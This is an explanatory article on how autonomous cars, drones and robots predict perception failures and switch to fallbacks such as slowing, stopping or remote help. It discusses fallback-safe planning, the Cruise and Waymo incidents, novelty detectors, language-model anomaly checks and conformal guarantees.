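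## What should a robot do once it is warned?

A warning prevents a failure only if someone or something acts on it. In a Tesla the driver has to respond, but a robot can also respond by itself with a fallback, a safer behaviour that replaces its normal one. If the warning comes before the trip, the robot can choose another route, as CPIP did, or leave the difficult stretch to a person, as Gurău and colleagues proposed. A robot that is already moving has fewer options, and each depends on some part of the system still working.

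### Five fallbacks and what they depend on

The table starts with the fallback that gives up the least of the robot's task.

| Fallback | What the robot gives up | What must still work |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | Some time | The brakes, and enough perception to keep driving |
| Switch to another sensor or a simpler controller | Some ability, such as telling types of object apart | The second sensor, and a correct diagnosis of what failed |
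| Stop or hover | Progress, at least for now | Brakes or flight control, and a place where standing still is safe |
| Ask a remote operator | A decision, or the driving itself | The radio link, and an operator who is free and can see the problem |
| Hand control to a person | All of the driving | An attentive person with enough time to take over |

Slowing down gives the software more images of each metre of road and shortens the braking distance, but it can't restore missing information. If glare hides a tree from a drone's camera, a slower drone still hits the tree, though with less force.

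*Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews several ways of operating without a failed sensor. One system switches to inertial sensors when vision fails, and another stops a car using only its wheel-speed and steering sensors. Other systems assume there is an obstacle in the area the failed sensor covered. Zheng and colleagues point out that most such methods assume the vehicle identifies the fault immediately, but real faults are often gradual or ambiguous.

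Stopping is harder for a drone than for a car. A drone needs an estimate of its own movement to hover in place, so it may drift if it loses its visual odometry. Hovering also wouldn't help the forest drone, which needs camera movement to estimate depth.

*Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two ways a remote operator can help, remote assistance and remote driving. In remote assistance, the operator gives advice, such as a series of points to drive through, and the car does the driving. In remote driving, the operator steers and brakes in real time, so it depends more on the radio link. Remote assistance depends more on the car's own software, so advice to proceed is of little use to a car that can't detect the obstacle in front of it.

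Handing control to a person on board requires the least from the car's software, but that person may not have been watching the road.

### How far a car travels on a seven-second warning

Suppose a car is travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h) towards an obstacle that its software has missed. If it brakes at 6 m/s², it stops in 30/6 = 5 seconds and covers 30²/(2 × 6) = 75 m. Each second of delay before braking adds 30 m. A warning seven seconds ahead, the lead time reported for the BMW cars, would come 210 m before the obstacle, which leaves the car (210 − 75)/30 = 4.5 seconds to start braking.

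An automatic brake that reacts after one second stops the car in 105 m, half the available distance. It could instead brake at a gentler 2.5 m/s² after the same delay, which would use all 210 m but make a false alarm less dangerous for the traffic behind.

A person may need much longer. In research cited by Gurău and colleagues, some people needed 15 seconds to resume control, and some needed 40 seconds to drive steadily. At 30 m/s, the car would travel 450 m in 15 seconds and 1,200 m in 40 seconds. These are the slowest times, but a car has to allow for slow drivers. Even a driver who starts braking after six seconds would hit the obstacle at about 23 m/s.

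Slowing down first gives the driver more time. Suppose the car responds to the warning by braking at 3 m/s² until it reaches 15 m/s. This takes 5 seconds and 112.5 m, which leaves 97.5 m. Stopping from 15 m/s takes less than 19 m, so the driver has another 5.25 seconds before having to brake. The total is 10.25 seconds instead of 4.5, which is still too short for a driver who needs 15.

Heavy rain and snow can reduce this margin by making roads slippery, and they also make perception failures more likely. If the car can brake at only 3 m/s², it needs 150 m to stop, and the time available before braking falls from 4.5 seconds to 2. The BMW predictor also gives only the probability of a coming takeover. Without the cause or the distance to the obstacle, the car couldn't determine how hard to brake.

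### Keeping an escape route open

Once the car is 70 m from the obstacle, braking alone can't prevent a collision, however accurate the warning. Zheng and colleagues use the term "inevitable failure set" for the states from which no available action can prevent a failure. A robot that waits for a warning before looking for a fallback may already be in one of these states.

*Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC* (Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone, 2023) presents a planner that keeps a fallback available at every step. It builds on model predictive control (MPC), in which a robot plans a short distance ahead, carries out only the first action, then plans again from its new position.

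Before the robot sets out, an engineer identifies states in which it can stay safe without its perception software. Sinha and colleagues call these states the recovery set. For a delivery drone, the set might contain every state in which the drone has landed in a field, because a landed drone doesn't need to detect obstacles. The engineer also decides how much perception error the planner should tolerate in normal operation and which sensors the robot can still rely on if its vision fails, such as those for speed and tilt.

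While the robot is moving, it repeats these steps:

1. The planner computes a normal plan that leads towards the goal and a fallback plan that ends in the recovery set. The fallback plan uses only the sensors that the robot can rely on without vision.
2. The planner makes both plans start with the same action, and the robot carries out that action.
3. A monitor checks the next image. If it raises no alarm, the planner computes two new plans.
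4. If the monitor raises an alarm, the robot ignores the new perception estimate and carries out the rest of the fallback plan from the previous step.

The fallback stays available because both plans start with the same action, and the robot takes only that action between checks. The robot also made the fallback plan before the alarm, so the plan doesn't depend on the estimate that the monitor has just rejected.

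The fallback plan has to work for every error and disturbance that the engineer has allowed for. Let Rₖ be the set of all states that the robot could be in after k steps of this plan, S the set of safe states, and L the recovery set. For a plan of T + 1 steps, the planner requires

Rₖ ⊆ S for k = 0, 1, …, T, and Rₖ ⊆ L for k = T + 1.

Suppose wind can push a drone sideways at up to 0.33 m/s, as in the researchers' simulations, and a landing without vision takes three seconds. If the drone can't correct for the drift, it could land a metre from the intended spot. The planner has to choose a spot at least a metre from the nearest road, plus a little more to allow for error in the drone's starting position.

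In one simulation, a drone had to cross a strip of ground representing a busy road. It slowed down and kept a landing area on the near side within reach until its planner found a path with a safe landing on the far side, then it crossed. A second planner searched for a landing path only after vision had failed, and its drone came down on the road. In another simulation, vision failed during a landing. The drone with a fallback plan climbed away, while a drone whose plan relied on vision always working crashed. Both simulations used a perfect failure monitor, so they tested only the planning.

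Sinha and colleagues tested an imperfect monitor on a simulated aircraft taxiing along a runway. A neural network trained on 40,000 images from clear mornings estimated the aircraft's position from a camera, but the tests also included rain, snow and darkness. The fallback was to brake to a stop. The researchers set the alarm threshold using 100 runs and tested it on 900 others. With the permitted risk set at 10%, the aircraft never left the runway in these tests. Over 80% of the runs that the fallback cut short would otherwise have ended in failure.

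The remaining stops, somewhat under a fifth, were unnecessary because the aircraft would have stayed on the runway anyway. In most of these cases, the monitor had probably detected a real perception error, since it almost never raised an alarm in runs without one. A monitor trained to predict task failures might avoid some of these stops, and Sinha and colleagues suggest work toward one.

This kind of planning can slow a robot even when nothing fails, as it did when the drone approached the road. If the engineer sets a higher tolerance for perception error, the robot switches to the fallback less often but has to keep further away from every hazard.

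It would also be harder to find a recovery set for a car, because the safety of a car stopped in a traffic lane depends on the drivers behind it, while a drone in an empty field is safe whatever others do. Zheng and colleagues describe a similar weakness in car planners that check in advance for a safe way to stop. These planners assume that other road users behave as modelled, for example by obeying traffic rules.

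### When is a stopped car safe?

A car can try several fallbacks before it stops. In Aslam and colleagues' voting system, the mildest response is to outvote a single perception program. The car switches to the rule-based lidar program only if a second monitor finds objects unlike those in the training data. If the car has to call for help, a remote operator can change the driving mode, drive the car or send someone to it. The car regains control only after the operator confirms that the problem is over.

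If no milder response is enough, the car should reach a minimal risk condition. SAE International, an engineering standards body, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. The car reaches it through a minimal risk manoeuvre, such as pulling onto the hard shoulder.

Brettin and colleagues stress that a minimal risk can still be unacceptably high. Several of them had earlier simulated a remotely driven car that loses its radio link on a city street and brakes in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. Braking this way was unsafe under their assumptions about braking and reaction times.

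They therefore propose allowing remote control only where the car could carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre by itself, using a dedicated system. For example, an operator could guide a car through roadworks only if the car could still reach an adequate stopping place after losing the link. This resembles the planner's rule for the drone, but applies to the choice of road instead of each step of the drive.

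A stopped car also has to be moved again. *Automated vehicles* (Kröger and Brettin, 2026) lists nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, including flash ice, poor lane markings and interference by passengers. EU rules let a fully automated car drive on only after its own checks or an operator confirm that the cause of the stop is gone. According to Kröger and Brettin, the rules don't specify how to remove a car whose fault remains. They also don't cover partial faults, such as the loss of a backup power supply, after which the car might still be able to drive to a safer place.

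Countries have different rules on who may move the car. In Germany, a remote operator can approve a manoeuvre that the car proposes or suggest another one. In Switzerland, only a driver at the scene may move a car that can't leave by itself. A remote operator has to understand what is happening in and around the car, perhaps after a long quiet period and while responsible for other cars. Kröger and Brettin think mistakes are likely, but expect fewer as operators gain experience.

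### The Cruise car that moved again

A fallback can injure someone if it relies on wrong information. On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a car hit a woman and threw her in front of a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors company. Fortune (2024) reported that the taxi ran her over, stopped after detecting her, and wrongly classified the crash as a side impact. It then began to pull over with the woman pinned between its wheels and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 m). She survived with severe injuries.

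Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. According to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*, Exponent found that the car's software failed to detect where the woman was, misidentified which part of the car had hit her, and misjudged the car's own position. These errors led the car to keep moving instead of making an emergency stop.

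*When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) describes the crash as a case in which a sudden stop caused more harm. In Fortune's report, however, the car stopped and then dragged the woman when it started moving again, which suggests that the further harm came from the renewed movement rather than the stop.

Pulling over is often better than stopping in a lane because it gets the car out of traffic, but it requires a correct picture of what is around the car, and sometimes of what is under it. Staying still after the crash would have required only working brakes. After a collision, a car should therefore stay where it is by default until a person or a reliable sensor can confirm that moving would not endanger anyone. Neither news report mentions a learned failure predictor, so the crash is evidence about the choice of fallback but not about the accuracy of warnings.

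On 24 October, California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits. According to Cruise, the department's reasons included the company's failure to disclose the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Many of Cruise's leaders lost their jobs, and the company cut its workforce by 24%, according to Koopman (2024).

### A thousand cars and one power cut

Asking a person for help works best when cars need help at different times. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco disabled traffic signals and mobile networks. Many of the roughly 1,000 Waymo robotaxis in the city stopped and blocked traffic, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). Fortune's *What happened when Waymo robotaxis met a San Francisco blackout* (2025) reported that Waymo suspended the service that evening and resumed it the next evening.

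CleanTechnica's *Autonomously Navigating the Real World* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation. Waymo designed its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but a car sometimes requests confirmation before it proceeds. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday. The outage caused a spike in requests, and some cars waited so long for an answer that they added to the congestion.

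An example with invented numbers shows how quickly such a queue can form. Suppose 40 operators each take 30 seconds to answer a request, so together they can answer 80 a minute. If each of 1,000 cars sends one request an hour, about 17 requests arrive a minute and few cars have to wait. During a power cut, each car might drive for only five minutes before it has to send another. Up to 200 requests a minute would arrive at first, and the queue would grow until about 600 cars were stopped at any moment, each for around seven and a half minutes.

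According to a commentary at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, some robotaxis were also blocking others, so clearing the streets could require moving particular cars first. This is difficult if the software and the remote operators treat each car separately. The failure of the mobile networks could have made remote help harder too, although Waymo's explanation refers to the number of requests.

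During the blackout, Waymo had its cars pull over and park, then returned them to their depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. The company also announced an update to help the cars cross junctions "more decisively" when the traffic lights are out. Fewer confirmation requests would shorten the queue, but a car that crosses without requesting confirmation also loses a check on its decision.

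Other stopped robotaxis have caused similar problems. Tandon and colleagues list a 2023 incident in which about ten robotaxis stopped together in the narrow streets of San Francisco's North Beach. In 2026, a robotaxi in Austin blocked an ambulance on its way to a fatal shooting until emergency workers moved the car by hand. The car hit nobody, so a safety record that counted only collisions would leave out the harm it did.

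### False alarms and switching back

The right threshold for a warning depends on the fallback it triggers. Suppose a missed failure does 100 units of harm, a needless slowdown does 1 and a needless stop on a motorway does 25. Under the cost rule from the first section, the car should slow down when the probability of failure exceeds 1/101, or about 1%, but stop only when it exceeds 25/125, or 20%. These thresholds hold only if either response would prevent the failure, which is less certain for slowing down. A needless stop also does more harm when many other cars have stopped nearby, as in the Waymo case.

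Frequent fallbacks don't necessarily help a robot complete more trips. In *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving*, Tsai and Hariri (2026) gave a simulated car faulty route commands and compared monitors over 108 runs each. With a monitor that checked only for immediate driving risks, the car had almost 50 fallbacks per run and completed 40% of its trips, compared with 44% without any monitor. With a monitor that also checked whether the car could still finish its route, it had about five fallbacks per run and completed 73%. The faults were in the commands, not in perception, so the figures may differ for failure predictors.

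If the failure score hovers around the threshold, the robot may also switch repeatedly between its normal behaviour and the fallback, which engineers call chattering. A car that brakes and accelerates every second is unpleasant to ride in and hard for other drivers to predict. The Milton Keynes study had the same problem with rapidly changing decisions.

One remedy is to use two thresholds. For example, a car could slow down when the score rises above 0.5 and resume its speed only after the score has stayed below 0.3 for three seconds. PAAD's requirement of three high scores in a row also filters out brief false alarms, but it delays the response. If a car's monitor produced one score a second, the car would travel 60 m at 30 m/s while waiting for the second and third scores.

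Sinha and colleagues' planner avoids chattering by not allowing a return to normal operation after an alarm, so a single false alarm ends normal operation permanently. Even with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per one-second window, far below the 5% in the first section's example, this would happen after about 17 minutes on average. That average assumes that false alarms occur independently. If they came in clusters, the robot would run longer on average before the first one.

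Requiring a person to approve each restart would also prevent chattering, but it takes staff. If each of 1,000 cars made one needless stop a day and an operator took ten minutes to resolve it, the fleet would need about 167 hours of work a day, or 21 eight-hour shifts.

A robot could instead adjust its caution gradually, without switching between two modes. Zheng and colleagues describe a 2026 method by Yun and Azizan that widens the safety margin as the perception system's estimated uncertainty grows. But if the estimate is too low for an unfamiliar image, the margin will be too small, and the robot will have no separate alarm to warn it.

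## Can a predictor warn of a failure it has never seen?

A failure predictor trained on past failures is itself a learned model, so an unfamiliar image can mislead it just as it misleads the perception software. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty Estimates* (2018) demonstrates this with a very small network that predicts whether a heading will lead to a collision. The training data contained no obstacles on the robot's left. When one appeared there, the network labelled some collision headings as safe. CPIP had the same weakness, since most of its mistakes involved causes of failure that looked unlike those in its training data.

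In the small example, predictions from several versions of the network varied more for the left side than the right, so a cautious controller would have picked a heading that was certainly safe. However, Richter and Roy (2017), in *Safe Visual Navigation via Deep Learning and Novelty Detection*, argue that ensembles and dropout may not give accurate uncertainty estimates for inputs very different from the training data. They instead used novelty detection, in which a separate model measures only how familiar an image is.

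### Measuring how familiar an image is

Their model is an autoencoder, a neural network that learns to copy its own input. One half compresses the image into a short list of numbers, and the other half rebuilds the image from that list. The list is far too short to store every pixel, so the network learns to use it for patterns that recur in the training images, such as the edges of a road. An image made of the same patterns comes back nearly intact, but one with strange shapes comes back wrong. A common measure of the damage is

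error = (1/N) Σ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where xᵢ is one of the image's N pixel values and x′ᵢ is the rebuilt value. A high error marks the image as novel. Training requires only ordinary images, with no examples of failure.

Richter and Roy's robot navigated with a learned network in familiar surroundings and reverted to a safer behaviour when the autoencoder flagged an image as unfamiliar. In familiar types of environment, it drove 50% faster than with the safe behaviour alone. A false alarm therefore only slows the robot. If the autoencoder wrongly flagged a fifth of a familiar route, the robot would still average about 36% above the safe speed. The robot could also collect training data safely in new places, which would make them familiar.

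Richter and Roy claim that this allows a robot to work in arbitrary environments "without concern for whether it has received the appropriate training". That is true only if the autoencoder flags every image on which the network would fail and the safe behaviour is safe everywhere.

A robot can also learn what ground is familiar from where it has stepped. In *Safe Robot Navigation via Multi-Modal Anomaly Detection* (2020), a person steered a four-legged robot over various terrain, and software marked every spot in the camera images where a foot had landed. The image patches around those spots became the "known" class, and the robot treats anything else as unknown. Firm ground that looks different from anything it has stepped on therefore counts as unknown too.

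*SCALE* (2024) uses novelty to choose a way back when a robot has strayed from its route. The robot predicts what it would see along several possible paths and follows the one with the least novel views, which leads towards places it recognises.

### Predicting crashes in unfamiliar weather

In *Misbehaviour Prediction for Autonomous Driving Systems* (2019), Stocco, Weiss and colleagues tested whether novelty predicts crashes. Their tool, SelfOracle, monitored three driving networks in the Udacity driving simulator. The networks and SelfOracle's autoencoders learned from laps that people had driven in normal conditions. The researchers then let the networks drive through darkness, rain, snow and fog, which grew and faded on a 60-second cycle.

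SelfOracle sets its threshold without any crash data. It fits a gamma distribution to the errors from normal driving and finds the value that only a chosen share of them should exceed. In one example, the distribution has a shape of 15 and a rate of 392, so the average error is about 0.038. For a false-alarm rate of 1%, the threshold is about 0.065, or 1.7 times the average. SelfOracle compares the average error over recent frames with this threshold, so that one odd frame doesn't trigger an alarm.

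A warning counted as correct only if it came in a three-second window that ended more than four seconds before the car crashed or left the road. The table gives the results for the type of autoencoder that caught the most crashes at the 5% setting.

| Intended false-alarm rate | Crashes caught | False alarms, normal conditions | False alarms, changed conditions | Share of warnings correct, changed conditions |
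|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% (405 of 526) | 4.6% | 11.9% | 28% |
| 1% | 56% (294 of 526) | 0.2% | 5.2% | 32% |

The paper's introduction pairs the 77% with a false-alarm rate of 1% in normal conditions, but the results table gives 4.6% at that threshold.

Even the 11.9% understates how often the alarm was on, because Stocco and colleagues counted each unbroken run of false alarms as one. The same table lists 16,242 uneventful windows for another autoencoder, which raised no alarms at the 1% setting. At the 5% setting, the best autoencoder left only 7,622 windows free of alarms, so its alarm was apparently on for about 53% of the uneventful driving in changed conditions.

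This would also explain why SelfOracle's accuracy hardly fell when the researchers required warnings up to six seconds before the crash. The researchers suggest that this was partly due to the test tracks, where bad conditions built up smoothly. An alarm that is on for half of the uneventful driving in bad weather is also likely to be on six seconds before a crash. SelfOracle seems to have detected unfamiliar weather more than coming crashes. That may be enough reason for a car to slow down, but the researchers scored the alarms on recorded images, and no car responded to them.

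### When unfamiliar doesn't mean dangerous

Novelty and danger are different properties, so a novelty detector can be wrong in two ways.

| | The software copes | The software fails |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar image | No warning, correctly | Missed failure, such as a known forest path in deep shadow |
| Unfamiliar image | False alarm, such as a corridor in a new colour | Correct warning, such as traffic cones absent from the training data |

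The corridor and the cones come from *Robustness to Out-of-Distribution Inputs via Task-Aware Generative Uncertainty* (2018), which tested a simulated robot car. Its method estimates uncertainty about a collision instead of novelty in general, so changes unrelated to collisions should matter less. In the cone test, uncertainty was low in familiar scenes and high when cones were in view. The method did better than the other methods tested, at least at settings where the car drove mostly by itself.

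*Novelty Detection via Network Saliency in Visual-based Deep Learning* (2019) reduces harmless novelty in another way. Before the autoencoder receives an image, a saliency step picks out the parts that matter most to the driving network. If the network ignores the sky, a strange cloud should then have little effect on the novelty check. But the network may also ignore a strange obstacle on the road, and the novelty check could then miss it too.

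Neither method helps much with images that are familiar but hard. If an autoencoder's training images include plenty of low sun, it will probably rebuild a glaring white patch well, since a plain patch is easy to copy. A predictor trained on past failures is better suited to this case because it can learn that such patches lead to bad depth estimates. The two kinds of model cover different failures, so a robot could reasonably use both.

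### Unfamiliar obstacles on a simulated moon

Pohland and Tomlin (2024), in *Competency-Aware Planning for Probabilistically Safe Navigation Under Perception Uncertainty*, combine novelty with the perception network's own confidence. Their simulated vehicle drives across a lunar landscape using a network that classifies terrain, such as smooth ground or the edge of a crater. The network had never been trained on astronauts, ladders or buildings. The vehicle's score for an image rests on the inequality

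P(correct) ≥ P(correct, if the image is familiar) × P(image is familiar).

The classifier gives the first probability on the right, and an autoencoder's error gives the second. Suppose the classifier is 95% confident about an image that has only a 10% chance of being familiar. The score is 0.95 × 0.10, or about 10%. For an image that is almost certainly familiar (98%) but hard to classify (60%), the score is about 59%. The score can therefore fall because an image is unfamiliar or because it is hard to classify, provided that the classifier's confidence is accurate on familiar images. The Oxford group found with road signs that a classifier's confidence can be badly misleading.

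The score was close to 1 for nearly all the images that the network classified correctly, and below 0.3 for most images with unfamiliar objects. Familiar images that the network misclassified mostly scored between 0.3 and 1, so they were harder to separate from the correctly classified ones. The method detected these misclassifications about as well as existing methods did, but was much better at recognising unfamiliar images.

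One score for a whole image doesn't show where the problem is, so Pohland and Tomlin also divide the image into segments, hide one at a time, and have another network reconstruct it from its surroundings. A large reconstruction error marks the segment as unfamiliar. The planner can then reject paths that cross unfamiliar segments, or the vehicle can back up and turn away from them.

They ran each version of the planner 50 times, in five scenarios with astronauts, ladders and a habitat. The robot could collide with something during a run and still reach its goal.

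| Information used | Response | Reached the goal | Ran out of time | Had a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 62% | 38% | 70% |
| Whole image | Back up and turn | 10% | 90% | 4% |
| Segments | Back up and turn | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| Segments | Choose another path | 88% | 12% | 8% |
| Both | Back up and turn | 88% | 12% | 2% |
| Both | Choose another path | 100% | 0% | 4% |

The whole-image score prevented almost all the collisions but made the vehicle nearly useless, because its routes ran close to unfamiliar objects and it kept backing away from them. Locating the unfamiliar part of the image let the vehicle drive past. The collision rates of the last four versions differ by at most four runs in 50, which is too small a difference to rank them.

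Pohland and Tomlin attribute the remaining collisions partly to the camera's narrow view. The vehicle has no memory, so it can hit an obstacle that has just left the image. They also acknowledge that the method assumes the problem lies in a particular part of the image, which wouldn't be true of fog or a blurred lens. The unfamiliar objects in these trials were all obstacles, so avoiding them was always right. The vehicle might have taken needless detours around anything unfamiliar but harmless, such as fresh wheel tracks.

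### A fast check and a slow one

A robot needs some general knowledge of the world to tell harmless novelty from dangerous novelty. Researchers have tried to get this knowledge from large language models, which are networks trained on vast amounts of text from the internet. *Real-Time Anomaly Detection and Reactive Planning with Large Language Models* (Sinha, Elhafsi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an air taxi approaching a rooftop that is on fire. The taxi's vision software may locate the landing pad perfectly, so a predictor of perception errors would give no warning.

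Their system, AESOP, begins with a fast check. An object detector lists what the camera sees, and a small language model converts the list into an embedding, a long row of numbers that represents its meaning. AESOP compares this embedding e with the embeddings eᵢ of past observations from safe operation. In the simplest version, the novelty score is

score = −maxᵢ (e · eᵢ) / (|e| |eᵢ|),

which is the similarity to the closest past observation with the sign reversed. AESOP raises an alarm when the score exceeds a threshold that 95% of the past observations stay below. Suppose the threshold is −0.95. An observation with a closest similarity of 0.98 scores −0.98 and passes, while one with 0.90 scores −0.90 and triggers the slow check.

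In the slow check, a large language model receives the list of objects and decides whether the robot should continue or use one of several fallbacks. The researchers tested both stages on written descriptions of scenes from an air taxi. A model with 110 million parameters distinguished ordinary scenes from unusual ones with 93% accuracy, compared with 86% for GPT-4 reasoning step by step. The smaller model had the advantage of comparing each scene with past ones, which covered almost every ordinary object in the test. Its accuracy depended more on the variety of objects in those past scenes than on the number of scenes.

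In the slow check, GPT-4 chose a fallback for 89% of the dangerous anomalies and 10% of the harmless ones. Llama 2, a much smaller model, chose one for 52% and 46%, which is little better than guessing. These models date from 2023, and current ones would probably do better. The slow check still misses some dangerous scenes that the fast check catches. If the fast check caught 95% of the dangerous scenes and the slow check recognised 89% of those, AESOP would catch about 85% overall.

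In the slow check, step-by-step answers from remote models took an average of 3.1 seconds with GPT-3.5 and 18.9 seconds with GPT-4. Detecting the objects and computing the embedding took about 0.05 seconds on a small computer suited to drones. A drone flying at 2.5 metres per second would cover about 8 metres while waiting for GPT-3.5 and 47 metres while waiting for GPT-4.

AESOP handles the delay by extending the 2023 planner that keeps an escape route open. After an alarm, its fallback plans all begin with the same movements, so each remains possible until the language model answers. The drone usually slows down while it waits. In 500 simulated flights, the drone always reached the landing area that the language model had chosen. The 2023 planner, which does not account for the delay, succeeded in 23% of flights, and a planner that searched for an escape route only after the answer arrived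 succeeded in 15%.

The perfect result follows from the design as long as the answer arrives on time. The simulations assumed a delay of at most 1.5 seconds, less than half the average later measured for GPT-3.5. They also didn't test whether the language model chose the right landing area.

Sinha and colleagues also flew a real drone that had to land on a red box. It had to divert to a blue box if another drone occupied the red one, and hover in a holding zone if both were occupied. In another scenario, a keyboard on the ground triggered the fast check because the drone had no record of one, and GPT-3.5 correctly decided that the landing could continue.

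### Weaknesses in the description of the scene

AESOP's decisions can only be as good as the list of objects. In tests with a driving simulator, the anomalies included a picture of a stop sign on a billboard and a truck carrying traffic lights. Mistral, a larger embedding model, detected 95% of them with a 5% false-alarm rate, but for this test the researchers had corrected the lists by hand or from the simulator's records. With the detector's own lists, accuracy was at most 70%. The detector often described the simulator's ordinary stop signs as "an image of a stop sign", which made them resemble the one on the billboard.

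The researchers also tried CLIP, a model that computes an embedding directly from an image. It caught 86% of the anomalies with a false-alarm rate of 5% and needed no list. But when its past observations came only from other routes, the false-alarm rate rose to 57%, because CLIP's embeddings also reflect how a street looks. Sinha and colleagues' table shows a smaller effect on the text-based versions, with Mistral's false-alarm rate rising from 5% to 19%, although the paper says such differences don't affect them.

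Many robots that handle objects now use vision-language-action policies, networks that turn images and a written instruction directly into movements. *Physical AI* points out that an image can show an object's shape while leaving its weight, friction and contact with the gripper uncertain. A gripper may close without securing a cup in a scene that looks ordinary, so a list of visible objects would give no warning.

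Newer monitors for such robots therefore use signals from inside the policy, as in two 2026 studies from the first section, *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* and *Detecting and Explaining Robot Policy Failures from Sparse Internal Features*. These signals may reveal trouble that the image doesn't show, but a monitor that learns which signals precede failure is still trained on past examples.

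### What 99 past failures can promise

Statistical methods can limit how often a predictor misses a failure, even when nobody understands how the predictor works. Suppose the predictor has scored 99 recorded failures, with higher scores meaning more danger. Engineers then set the alarm to sound at or above the fifth-lowest score.

A new failure's score can fall into any of 100 places: below all the old scores, between two neighbouring ones, or above them all. If the new failure arises in the same way as the old ones, each place is equally likely. The alarm misses the failure only in the lowest five places, so the chance of a miss is at most 5 in 100. This method is called conformal prediction. In general, with n past failures and an alarm at the k-th lowest score,

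chance of a miss ≤ k / (n + 1).

The formula also gives the number of past failures needed to promise a given limit. A limit of 5% needs at least 19 past failures, a limit of 1% needs 99, and a limit of 0.1% needs 999. With the 11 failures in PAAD's corn field test, the lowest possible limit is 1 in 12, or about 8%. The failures must also be separate events, so 99 windows taken from the moments before two crashes don't count as 99 failures.

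The guarantee covers only missed failures, so a predictor that gives random scores can meet it by sounding the alarm 95% of the time. The 5% miss rate is also an average over all the sets of 99 failures that the engineers might have collected. For roughly one set in ten, the true rate exceeds 8%.

The novelty detectors SelfOracle and AESOP set their thresholds from ordinary operation, so the thresholds can limit false alarms but not missed failures. Sinha and colleagues suggest using conformal prediction to turn such thresholds into precise guarantees, and cite *Sample-Efficient Safety Assurances using Conformal Prediction* (2021), by Luo and colleagues, as one of the works this could build on.

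Checking a statistical guarantee on a real robot takes many trials. The 2022 drone study *Failure Prediction with Statistical Guarantees for Vision-Based Robot Control* included 15 hardware flights in one setting. Even if all 15 had been failures and the predictor had caught every one, the true miss rate could still have been as high as 18%. The flights could therefore reveal that a guarantee was badly wrong, but there were too few to confirm a tight one.

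### Why a new environment breaks the promise

The calculation with 100 equally likely places works only if new failures resemble the old ones. Suppose a robot moves to a building where 30% of its failures involve glass doors, which were absent from the 99 recordings. If the predictor gives every glass door a low score, it misses all of those failures. If it still misses 5% of the others, its overall miss rate is 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.05, or 33.5%.

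False-alarm limits have already failed in this way in tests, for SelfOracle in changed weather and for AESOP on new routes.

The simplest solution is to set the threshold again with data from the new place. A day of ordinary driving supplies plenty of examples for measuring false alarms, but measuring missed failures is slow and possibly dangerous, because the robot first has to fail there or come close enough for a person to take over.

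If the new place has the same kinds of failure in a different mix, engineers can give more weight to old recordings of the kinds that are now common. They can also prepare for a limited change by setting a stricter limit on the miss rate in advance. If no kind of failure becomes more than three times as common, the miss rate can at most triple, from 5% to 15%. To guarantee 5% after such a change, they would need an initial limit of about 1.7%, which requires at least 59 past failures and causes more false alarms. Neither method covers a kind of failure that has never occurred before.

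A novelty detector can help decide whether the guarantee still applies. When too many images look unfamiliar, the robot can treat it as void and drive cautiously, as Richter and Roy's robot did. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a robot could reduce false alarms over time by storing the anomalies that the language model has classified as harmless, so that another keyboard on the ground doesn't trigger the slow check again. But if the model wrongly classified a danger as harmless, the robot would ignore that danger the next time too.

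A clean glass door could still pass all of these checks if the camera shows only an ordinary corridor behind it. The image looks familiar, the list of objects contains nothing unusual, and no recorded failure resembles it.
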